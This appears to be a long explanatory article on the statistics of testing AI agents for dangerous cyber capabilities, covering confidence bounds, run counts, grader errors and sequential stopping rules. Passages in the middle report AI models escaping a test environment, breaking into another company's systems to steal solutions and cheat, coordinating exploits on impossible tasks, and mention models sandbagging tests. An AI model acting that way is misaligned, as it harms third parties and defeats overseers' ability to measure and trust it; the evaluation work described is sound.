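| Counting "unique" crashes | Trusting an automatic grader or the agent's own report | Replay each success and test the grader on known answers |
| Tuning a fuzzer to a benchmark's known bugs | Answers in the training data or within the agent's reach | Hold tasks back and change the secret on every run |
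| A bug that no input can trigger | A task that the environment makes impossible | Complete the task by a known method under the same conditions |

**Repetitions.** The nine repeats that Zhang and colleagues collected spanned more than a month. On one program, the fuzzer Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on May 25, 2021, and lost to it on May 29, though neither fuzzer had changed. An agent's results may also shift with server load, so spreading the runs over several days gives a better average than doing them all in one afternoon. To compare two agents, the evaluator should alternate their runs so that poor conditions on a given day affect both.

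**Run length.** AFL's slow start on nm shows that a negative claim may hold only for the run length tested. If an evaluator had watched 30 of those runs for six hours and seen no crash, the 95% upper bound on the chance of finding one would have been 9.5%. By 24 hours the median run had found 14 crashes, so at least half the runs had succeeded. The bound would have been valid for six-hour runs but badly misleading about 24-hour runs. More six-hour runs without a crash would have lowered it without making it any more relevant to a full day.

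Paaßen and colleagues ran more than 600 fuzzing experiments and concluded that researchers with limited computing power should prioritize more runs over longer ones. That is reasonable for ranking fuzzers, although time limits below eight hours per run gave misleading rankings in their tests. But to claim that an agent cannot do something, an evaluator should first decide how large a token budget an attacker could give one attempt, because agents tend to succeed more often with larger budgets. The evaluator can then work out how many runs of that size to make.

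Klees and colleagues note that one long run also gives the results for every shorter limit. This works with an agent only if it has no information about its budget. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may explore several ideas, while one told it has 5 million would pursue its first.

**Starting state and hints.** An agent's starting state includes the files, tools and passwords it receives, any map of the network, and any advice in the prompt. Extra help may make success less likely, so an agent that fails with hints might succeed without them. In fuzzing, a valid starting file, which most researchers would have considered helpful, cut AFL's median crash count on nm from 448 to 23. A hint could similarly lead an agent to focus on the wrong server. An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent cannot do a task should therefore test several starting states, including one with no hints and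 one with the information a well-prepared attacker would have.

A positive claim can be too broad if the agent had help. If the prompt names the vulnerable server, a success shows that the agent can exploit a flaw once someone has pointed to it, but not that it can find one. The setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy raises the same problem.

Böhme and colleagues advise comparing a new fuzzer with the one it extends, under equivalent settings, so that any improvement is due to the new idea. For a dangerous capability, the baseline is what an actor can already do without the model. If a free vulnerability scanner can take over the test network on its own, an agent's success there is weak evidence of added danger.

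A claim that an agent cannot do a task needs a strong baseline, meaning a solver known to be capable of the task, such as a human expert or a stronger agent. If the expert also fails with the agent's time limit and tools, the test may be too hard or too restrictive to distinguish a harmless agent from a dangerous one. DARWIN's random substitute suggests that an evaluator who credits success to an elaborate scaffold should also run the model in a simple one.

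### Checking that a success is a success

Paaßen and colleagues tested fuzzers on 42 programs, each with one known bug, and had a repaired version of each. Whenever an input crashed the faulty version, they also ran it on the repaired one. If the repaired program crashed too, the fuzzer had not found the known bug.

Evaluators can apply this check to many hacking tasks by replaying the agent's commands on a fresh copy of the network, then on a copy without the flaw. If the attack works only on the first copy, the agent used the flaw. If it works on both, the agent got in some other way, perhaps with a password left in a file. Some attacks depend on timing, so one failed replay does not disprove a success, and evaluators should repeat the replay several times.

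Agents may also obtain the answer without doing the task. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case from an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which its models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took test solutions that helped them cheat. A correct answer from such a run doesn't show whether the agent can do the assigned task. The break-in, however, is stronger evidence of dangerous capability than most test scores, because the victim was a real company. Evaluators can preserve that evidence by recording cheating as a separate category, with a description of how the agent did it, rather than simply marking the run as a failure.

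Some precautions take little effort. If the task is to read a secret file, the evaluator can generate new contents for every run, so that an answer from training data or an earlier run will not pass. Böhme and colleagues suggest that fuzzer developers use one set of programs while building a tool and another to evaluate it. Evaluators can likewise adjust their scaffold and prompts on one set of tasks and hold back a separate set for the final evaluation.

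An automatic grader can still make mistakes. Suppose it misses a share m of real successes and accepts a share f of failures. An agent with success probability p will then appear to succeed at the rate

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Under the 285-run plan from the form above, if f is 1%, about 94% of tests will record at least one success for an agent that never succeeds. Evaluators will usually catch this error because they will want to look closely at any success.

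Missed successes are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look for them. If the grader misses 30% of successes (m = 30%), an agent exactly at the threshold will pass the test about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The 285 failures then support a bound of about 1.5%, which is the original 1.05% divided by 0.7. Testing the grader on results known to be correct is a better way to estimate m than reading a sample of failed runs, because an agent that rarely succeeds leaves few successes to miss. If the grader accepts all of 50 correct results, the 95% upper bound on m is 5.8%, provided those results are as varied as the ones agents produce. The grader should also accept a result when the agent reaches the goal by a method the task's designer never considered.

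### Checking that a failure could have been a success

A null result is evidence about the agent only if success was possible. When Paaßen and colleagues chose their 42 programs, they required a known input that triggered the bug and confirmed that the input worked on their own machines. They rejected another collection partly because some of its bugs came without such an input, so no one could know whether any fuzzer could trigger them.

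The equivalent for agents is a reference solution, a sequence of actions that completes the task. Someone should run it in the agent's environment, with the agent's tools, permissions and time limit, before the first run that counts and again after the last. The second check catches a server that broke during the runs. A solution that worked only on the designer's computer, with unrestricted internet access, does not show that the task was possible under the agent's conditions.

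Impossible tasks can also change how agents behave. According to the timeline that CSIS cites, the models that coordinated exploits through shared infrastructure at OpenAI were working on tasks that the company had accidentally made impossible. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed may spend its budget looking for a way to cheat, so an evaluator who sees cheating should check whether the task was solvable.

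### Where the comparison with fuzzing breaks down

Most fuzzing papers claim that one tool is better than another, and such a comparison can still be correct when errors affect both sides equally. If a grader misses half of all successes for two agents, rates of 2% and 1% will look like 1% and 0.5%, and the better agent will still usually score higher. But if the claim is that a single agent succeeds less than 1.05% of the time, flaws in the grader, the environment and the budget directly affect the estimate, because there is no second agent to cancel them out.

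Tests for a difference can also give false reassurance. Suppose an older model fails all ten runs and a new one succeeds in three of ten. The difference is not significant by Fisher's exact test, since a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. A developer who concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one would be seriously mistaken, because the important comparison is between the new model's success rate and the threshold rate.

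Fuzzing and agent evaluation also differ in cost. Zhang and colleagues give the example of testing five fuzzers on 23 programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each per fuzzer and program. That is 2,300 runs and 55,200 CPU hours. At an assumed price of five cents per CPU hour, the comparison costs about $2,760. If an agent run costs $100, the same money pays for 27 runs.

Each of those runs also gives less information, because an agent run often yields only a yes or a no, while a fuzzing run yields a count of bugs or the time to the first one. The recommendation of 10 to 20 runs was meant for ranking fuzzers and does not apply to claims that something is rare. Even after 20 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 14%.

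## How many runs a single task needs

The 95% upper confidence bound of 26% after ten failed runs comes from a short calculation. An agent with success probability p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

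| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as many.

Statistical software often gives 31% for ten failures instead of 26% because it calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A negative claim can be wrong in only one direction, so the one-sided figure of 26% is the right one. The evaluator should state which interval was used.

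The n in the formula counts independent runs, so the bound depends on which results are treated as independent. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated the automated tests on code from AI agents under an offline policy, and no verdict changed. For one group of results, from 25 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of changed verdicts is 4.95% if every piece of code is independent. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of affected tasks is 11.29%. If 13 pieces of code that the researchers could not evaluate are counted as changed verdicts, the upper bound on the rate for pieces of code is 27.17%.

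Crashed runs create the same problem in a capability test. Suppose 285 runs fail and five more crash. The bound is 1.05% if the evaluator leaves out the crashes and about 3.6% if they count all five as successes. An evaluator who cannot repeat the crashed runs should report both figures.

### Testing a negative claim

The plan that allowed one success in 46 runs for p0 = 10% can be adapted to any threshold. The evaluator chooses a number of runs, n, and a maximum number of successes, c, so that an agent with a success rate of exactly p0 would have c or fewer successes at most 5% of the time.

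With p0 = 1% and no successes allowed, 299 runs are enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. But an agent with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times below the threshold, gets through 299 runs without a success only 74% of the time. If the plan allows one success, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This plan needs 473 runs to keep false reassurance below 5%, and it clears the 0.1% agent 92% of the time.

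| Successes allowed | Runs needed for p0 = 1% | Power if the true rate is 0.1% | Power if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

An agent whose success rate is half the threshold fails even the largest of these tests more often than it passes. Reliably showing that such an agent is below the threshold would take thousands of runs, so a smaller test works only for agents far below it. If the evaluator expects the agent never to succeed, 299 runs are enough, and the larger plans add runs for little benefit.

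The pattern is similar at other thresholds. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers software agents trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. The total is 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

Passing the test does not mean that success is impossible. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, sets the number of test episodes at 96. If none succeeds, the success rate is below 5% at 99% confidence. But if the true rate were 1%, all 96 episodes would still fail 38% of the time. The protocol also records any success alongside the bound, because a single success proves that a route exists. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should do the same, because an agent that succeeds once in 473 runs passes the test, but the method it used may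 deserve a closer look.

Testing many tasks raises the risk of wrongly clearing an agent on at least one. If an agent is exactly at the threshold on ten tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose standard corrections, including Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tasks, each test may then wrongly clear an agent only 0.5% of the time, so a test with p0 = 1% needs 528 clean runs instead of 299.

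### Fifty-eight runs for every attempt

When p0 comes from the number of attempts that attackers will make, K, the required number of runs has a simple form. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a 5% chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. At the threshold, all K attempts fail with probability 0.95. The evaluator's n runs are like n/K rehearsals of the whole campaign, so they all fail with probability 0.95^(n/K). Setting this equal to 5% gives

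n = K × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4K

| Attacker attempts (K) | Clean runs needed | Cost at $100 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | $5,900 |
| 10 | 585 | $58,500 |
| 100 | 5,841 | $584,100 |
| 1,000 | 58,404 | $5.84 million |

If evaluators and attackers pay the same price per run, the evaluator has to spend about 58 times as much as all the attackers together. The multiple falls to about 28 if a 10% chance of a successful attack is acceptable, and rises to about 298 if only a 1% chance is. These multiples are minimums for a test that produces no successes, and a test with more power needs more runs. For a model that thousands of people could misuse, repeated runs alone will rarely support a strict negative claim.

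### Intervals when some runs succeed

Showing that an agent can do a task often takes far fewer runs than showing that it cannot. AISI reported that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. The observed success rate is 30%, but agents with quite different success probabilities could easily get the same result.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For three successes in ten runs, the lower limit is about 7%, the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

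This range is wide, but it can still answer some questions. Even if the true success rate were 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts on the same kind of network would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The result is much less informative about an attacker with only one attempt. Narrowing the range takes many more runs. Twelve successes in 40 runs would give about 17% to 47%, and 30 in 100 would give 21% to 40%.

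The calculation for showing that an agent is reliable is the same as for a null result, with successes and failures swapped. Showing at 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time requires 14 successes in a row. Showing a rate of at least 90% requires 29, and at least 99% requires 299.

Many evaluators use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. With an observed share of successes s, it is

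s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The formula fails when the success rate is near 0 or 1. If all ten runs fail, s is zero and so is the width of the interval, but ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. With one success in ten, the lower limit is −9%, which is below any possible success rate. The formula calculates the spread from the observed share, so an unluckily low count also makes the interval too narrow.

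*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that large samples do not reliably fix the problem. When the true success rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With 591 runs, the interval calculated from one success just reaches 0.5%. With 592, its upper limit falls to 0.4997%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever exactly one run succeeds.

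Recent work on AI evaluation has found the same weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated sets of 15 yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval contained the true rate 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a t-interval (a close relative of the normal approximation) and 69% for a bootstrap (which resamples the data).

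The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the spread separately for each candidate value of p instead of using the observed share. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

It has a sensible width even when every run fails.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p seemed plausible before the test. The Jeffreys prior gives somewhat more weight to values near 0 and 1. After x successes in n runs, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval covers its middle 95%. If the prior is reasonable, the evaluator can say that p has a 95% probability of being in this interval. A confidence interval does not support that statement, because its 95% is how often intervals made by the same method would contain p over repeated tests.

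| Successes in 10 runs | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 22% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 1.8% to 40% | 1.1% to 38% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 9% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 85% |

For three or six successes, the choice among the last three methods hardly matters. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Either is a good choice for describing how often an agent succeeds.

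Brown and colleagues make an exception for people who need the error rate never to exceed the stated level, and an evaluator who claims that an agent can't do something dangerous is in that position. With a one-sided 95% bound, the Jeffreys method would put the success rate below 1% after about 191 runs without a success, the Wilson method after 268 and the exact method after 299. But an agent with a true success rate of 1% has about a 15% chance of failing 191 runs in a row. Using Jeffreys instead of the exact method would save 108 runs but triple the risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%.

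### How far a null result should shift belief

An upper bound gives no probability that the agent is dangerous. To calculate one, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For n trials without a harmful output, it is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth of what they were.

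Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and assumes that an acceptable model produces harmful output half as often as a dangerous one. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so someone who began with a 50% belief that the model was dangerous should lower it only to 44%. The table gives the figures for other rates.

| Dangerous rate | Chance that a dangerous model gives a clean result | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50% |
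|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

If the dangerous rate is 1%, the same 520 prompts are strong evidence, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. If the rate is 0.1%, even one harmful output would be weak evidence of danger, raising the odds by a factor of only 1.54.

Kaur then assumes that no benchmark can have more than 100,000 independent trials. Under that limit, a clean result can halve the odds of danger only if the dangerous rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Cutting the odds by a factor of 100 requires a dangerous rate of at least about 0.009%. Agent runs usually cost far more than single prompts, so fewer are feasible. With 1,000 runs, a clean result can halve the odds only if the dangerous rate is at least about 0.14%.

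These figures depend on the acceptable rate. If an acceptable model never produces harmful output and a dangerous one does so on 0.1% of prompts, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.59, which lowers a 50% belief that the model is dangerous to 37%. The improvement is modest because a dangerous model would still pass 59% of the time.

### The same limit in life-critical software

Engineers met this problem decades earlier with aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average time to the first failure would still be 114 years.

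Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a popular way around the limit, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

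An evaluator who divides an attack into stages and multiplies their success rates makes a similar assumption, that success at one stage does not make success at the next more likely. If the agent succeeds at each of four stages 1% of the time, the product is one in 100 million. But an agent that happens to find a good approach may succeed at all four, so the overall rate may be higher.

A proof about part of the problem can reduce the number of runs more safely. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean executions. If testers can prove that the program works on all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, they can sample only from that thousandth and need only about three million. Likewise, if an attack is provably impossible from 90% of the starting states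 in a test, the evaluator can start every run from the other 10% and get the same bound with a tenth of the runs. However, the proof has to cover every method the agent might use, which is difficult for anything as complicated as a corporate network.

### When a run costs too much to repeat

Suppose each run costs $2,000 and the evaluator can afford ten. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the agent's success rate is 26%, and no statistical method will lower that bound to 1%. The evaluator can still make a weaker claim. Five failures in five runs are enough to show that an agent succeeds less than half the time, and 14 failures in 14 runs show that it succeeds less than 20% of the time. Either result may be useful if the threat is an attacker who gets only one attempt and needs good odds.

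AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* lists several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, that had only five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, so all of those runs failed. Five failures give an upper bound of 45% on the success rate, and the ten failures of Claude Opus 4.6 give 26%.

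The steps an agent completes before it fails can show how close it came to finishing and where it got stuck. AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which suggests that it usually stopped well short of the end. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Partial progress can help an evaluator decide where to use the next runs, but it does not lower the upper bound on the probability of complete success.

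A few informative trials can sometimes replace many weak ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which skilled testers elicit harmful output in 90% of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio (dangerous to acceptable) of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. It would take about 4,400 prompts to reach the same ratio if a dangerous model answered them harmfully only 0.1% of the time. But if the testers also succeed in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, five failed campaigns give a ratio of only 0.13. Kaur recommends measuring the testers' success rate against dangerous models, 90% in this example, on a reference model known to have the capability.

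This approach works when the evaluator wants to know whether a new agent is as capable as the reference. If the reference agent succeeds 90% of the time, an equally capable agent would fail three runs in a row once in a thousand tests. An agent with a 5% success rate would do so 86% of the time, so three failures are almost no evidence against a rate of 5%. The reference rate is also uncertain. Nine successes in ten runs give an exact confidence interval from 55% to nearly 100%. A model that recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms may also fail campaigns that would have succeeded elsewhere.

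Evaluators can also use what they knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers. For example, after ten failures and no successes, the Jeffreys interval ends at 22%, while an interval from a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely ends at 28%. The paper also warns that using a cautious upper bound as the best estimate can lead to poor decisions later.

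An informative prior can replace many runs. Suppose the evaluator's prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 20, which has an average success rate of just under 5%. After ten runs that all fail, the Bayesian 95% upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, the same as the exact bound after 30 failures. The prior is equivalent to 20 failed runs, so the evaluator needs to justify it.

Earlier versions of the model are the most obvious source of evidence, but relying on them is risky, as the "Cooling Tower" results show. If an evaluator had counted ten failures by the earlier version of Mythos Preview as runs of the newer one, the estimated success rate would have fallen from 30% to 15%. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier systems can do. Evidence from an older version is least reliable when the model has just improved,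 which is also when an evaluator most needs to know whether it has become dangerous.

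## Stopping early or adding runs

The sample sizes above assume the evaluator chose the number of runs before seeing any results. But agent runs finish one at a time and can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators are tempted to stop when the answer looks clear or to pay for a few more runs when it disappoints them.

Suppose p0 is 10% and the evaluator plans 29 runs, with no successes allowed, but one run succeeds. A planned test of 46 runs would have allowed one success, so the evaluator adds 17 runs. If another run succeeds, they extend the test to 61 runs, and so on. The table shows how often this procedure would clear an agent whose true success rate is 10%.

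| Total runs | Successes allowed | False reassurance if planned from the start | False reassurance if reached by extending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.5% |

Each time evaluators add runs, the agent gets another chance to pass, and any earlier pass still counts. This also makes the 95% upper bound calculated at the end wrong.

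Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's calculation that testing a clinical trial's data ten times raises a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Requiring a significance level of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%. Companies that compare two versions of a web page often check the results after every visitor, and *How Not To Run an A/B Test* puts the error rate for that practice at 26.1%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) notes that the error rate reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of visitors.

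Stopping early is harmless once the remaining runs cannot change the decision. Under the 29-run plan, a single success rules out the negative claim, so the evaluator can stop there without paying for the remaining runs. The error arises when the evaluator stops or continues in a way that creates new chances to pass.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The evaluator chooses two success rates, the threshold rate p0 and a lower rate p1 that would be acceptable, and updates one number after every run:

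ratio = probability of the results if p = p1 / probability of the results if p = p0

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), and each success multiplies it by p1/p0. The evaluator accepts a risk α of false reassurance and a risk β of a false alarm. They stop and clear the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and stop without making a negative claim when it falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise, they make another run.

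With p0 = 10%, p1 = 1%, α = 5% and β = 10%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.1 and each success by 0.1. The boundaries are 18 and 0.105. Here is a test in which only the twelfth run succeeds.

| After run | Successes so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 2.9 | Continue |
| 12 | 1 | 0.29 | Continue |
| 30 | 1 | 1.6 | Continue |
| 56 | 1 | 18.9 | Clear the agent |

If run 20 had also succeeded, the ratio would have dropped to 0.056 and the test would have ended without a negative claim. If no run had succeeded, the evaluator could have made the negative claim after 31 runs.

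Wald's boundaries are approximate but work well here. By exact calculation, the test clears the 10% agent 5.0% of the time and falsely flags the 1% agent 4.3% of the time. It averages 21 runs for the 10% agent and 38 for the 1% agent, compared with 46 for the fixed plan that allows one success. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to software agents, cites a theorem that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is exactly p0 or p1.

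Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed one with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the example, the sequential test needs 31 runs for an agent that never succeeds, 33% fewer than the 46 in the fixed plan that tolerates a success. But the fixed plan that allows no successes needs only 29. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when every run fails, no valid rule can do appreciably better than such a plan, even if it adapts to the results. The sequential test saves runs because it adds those needed to tolerate a success only if one occurs, while the 46-run plan includes them from the start.

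The number of runs is also unpredictable, and some tests last far longer than average. Tests take longest when the agent's true rate is between p0 and p1, averaging about 44 runs at 3%. In a simulation with normally distributed data, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) found an average of 24 observations when either hypothesis was true and 42 when the truth was halfway between, with one test taking 384. A variant with a built-in limit of 79 observations had similar error rates and averaged 27 and 37 observations in the same two cases. An evaluator using Wald's original test can set a maximum number of runs and make no negative claim if the ratio is still between the boundaries at that point. This can't increase false reassurance, but it will cause more false alarms.

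Evaluators who run several copies of an agent at once should count the results in the order the runs started. Successful runs often end early, while failing runs may continue until their budget runs out, so the first results can include too many successes.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Wald's test is used only to decide between two values of p chosen in advance, whereas a confidence sequence gives an interval for p after every run. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can check the results at any time, stop for any reason, and resume later. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing p only if the sample size was fixed in advance.

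One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine, for each possible value of p, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, or 5%, however long the game lasts. The evaluator rejects a value of p once the gambler betting against it would have $20, and the interval consists of the remaining values. The true value therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected. *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (2026) checked this kind of limit on 80,000 simulated sequences of up to 1,800 observations, and the error rates stayed at or below the limit, apart from sampling noise.

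After x successes in n runs, the gambler's money is

M(p) = average of rˣ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˣ over many alternative rates r / [pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

The evaluator must decide how to weight each alternative rate r in the average before the first run. For a negative claim, most of the weight should go to low rates. The next table shows how many runs it takes to claim that p is below 10% when the weights follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 100, which has a mean of about 1%.

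| Successes | Fixed plan | Wald's test | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 | 61 |
| 2 | 61 | 81 | 85 |

The evaluator must choose a row of the fixed plan in advance, but can move down the other two columns as successes occur, unless Wald's test has already ended in an alarm. The confidence sequence needs a few more runs than Wald's test, but it lets the evaluator change p0 after seeing the results, which is useful if a new threat model appears halfway through testing.

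This flexibility widens the interval more when the success rate is higher. If all alternative rates get equal weight, three successes in ten runs give an interval from 4% to 73%, compared with 7% to 65% for the exact fixed-sample method. A poor choice of weights also makes the test take longer, though usually not by much. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, also with bell-curve data, weights whose spread was off by a factor of 10 lengthened tests by less than 5% on average, and an error of a factor of 1,000 doubled their length.

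### A few planned looks

Many teams would rather check results a few times than after every run. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter significance level at each one, so the total error stays at 5%. They can stop when a score is precise enough, when it is clearly above or below a threshold, or when a meaningful difference between two models has become unlikely.

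The team tested this on stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when a model's score was known to within 2.5 points took 80% less evaluation than running the full benchmark. For pairs of models that differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60%. Pairs closer than 1.2 points typically needed the full benchmark. Measuring every model to within 2 points took 50% of the full evaluation. Dropping models that were clearly below 60 points, and measuring only the rest that precisely, reduced this to 30%.

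These savings come from benchmarks with about 14,400 questions, and the method relies on the normal approximation, which fails when successes are rare. But evaluators can apply the same idea using exact binomial calculations. For p0 = 10%, they could clear the agent after 35 runs with no successes, or after 48 runs with one success. The total risk of false reassurance is 5.0%, and the plan clears an agent with a 1% success rate 92% of the time, as the fixed 46-run plan does. It never takes more than 48 runs, and it averages about 38 for the 1% agent, the same as Wald's test. A plan like this is probably the best choice when runs are expensive, because the evaluator knows the maximum cost in advance.

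### Stopping at the first success

An evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent can ever do a task has no reason to continue after a verified success. Kaur calculates that if the testing procedure would produce and reproduce a false success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 100.

The success rate, however, is then misleading. If the first success comes on run 4, the evaluator has one success in four runs and might report 25%. But an agent with a true rate of 10% succeeds within its first four runs 34% of the time. If many evaluators tested this agent, and each stopped at the first success and reported 1/n, their average estimate would be

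−p ln(p) / (1 − p) = 26%

For an agent with a true success rate of 1%, the estimates would average 4.7%. They are too high because each evaluator stops right after a success, and those who get one early by luck report very high rates.

An evaluator who stops at the first success can still calculate valid bounds on p. If the first success came on run n, the 95% lower bound is 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n − 1)), because the n − 1 runs before it all failed. A first success on run 10 gives a lower bound of 0.5% and an upper bound of 28%. To estimate the rate more precisely, the evaluator should choose a number of additional runs, complete all of them, and leave the run that produced the first success out of the calculation. An evaluator who stops at the first success should say so, because readers could otherwise take "one success in ten runs" to mean that ten runs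 were planned, in which case the upper bound would be 39%.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's open-source tool optstop checks whether more data would make an estimate noticeably more precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two rules. The precision rule stops sampling when the 97% Bayesian interval for the success rate is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default. The stabilisation rule stops sampling when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies the rules both to repeated attempts at one question and to the average over a group of questions. For the group average, it uses a hierarchical model, which combines results from related questions.

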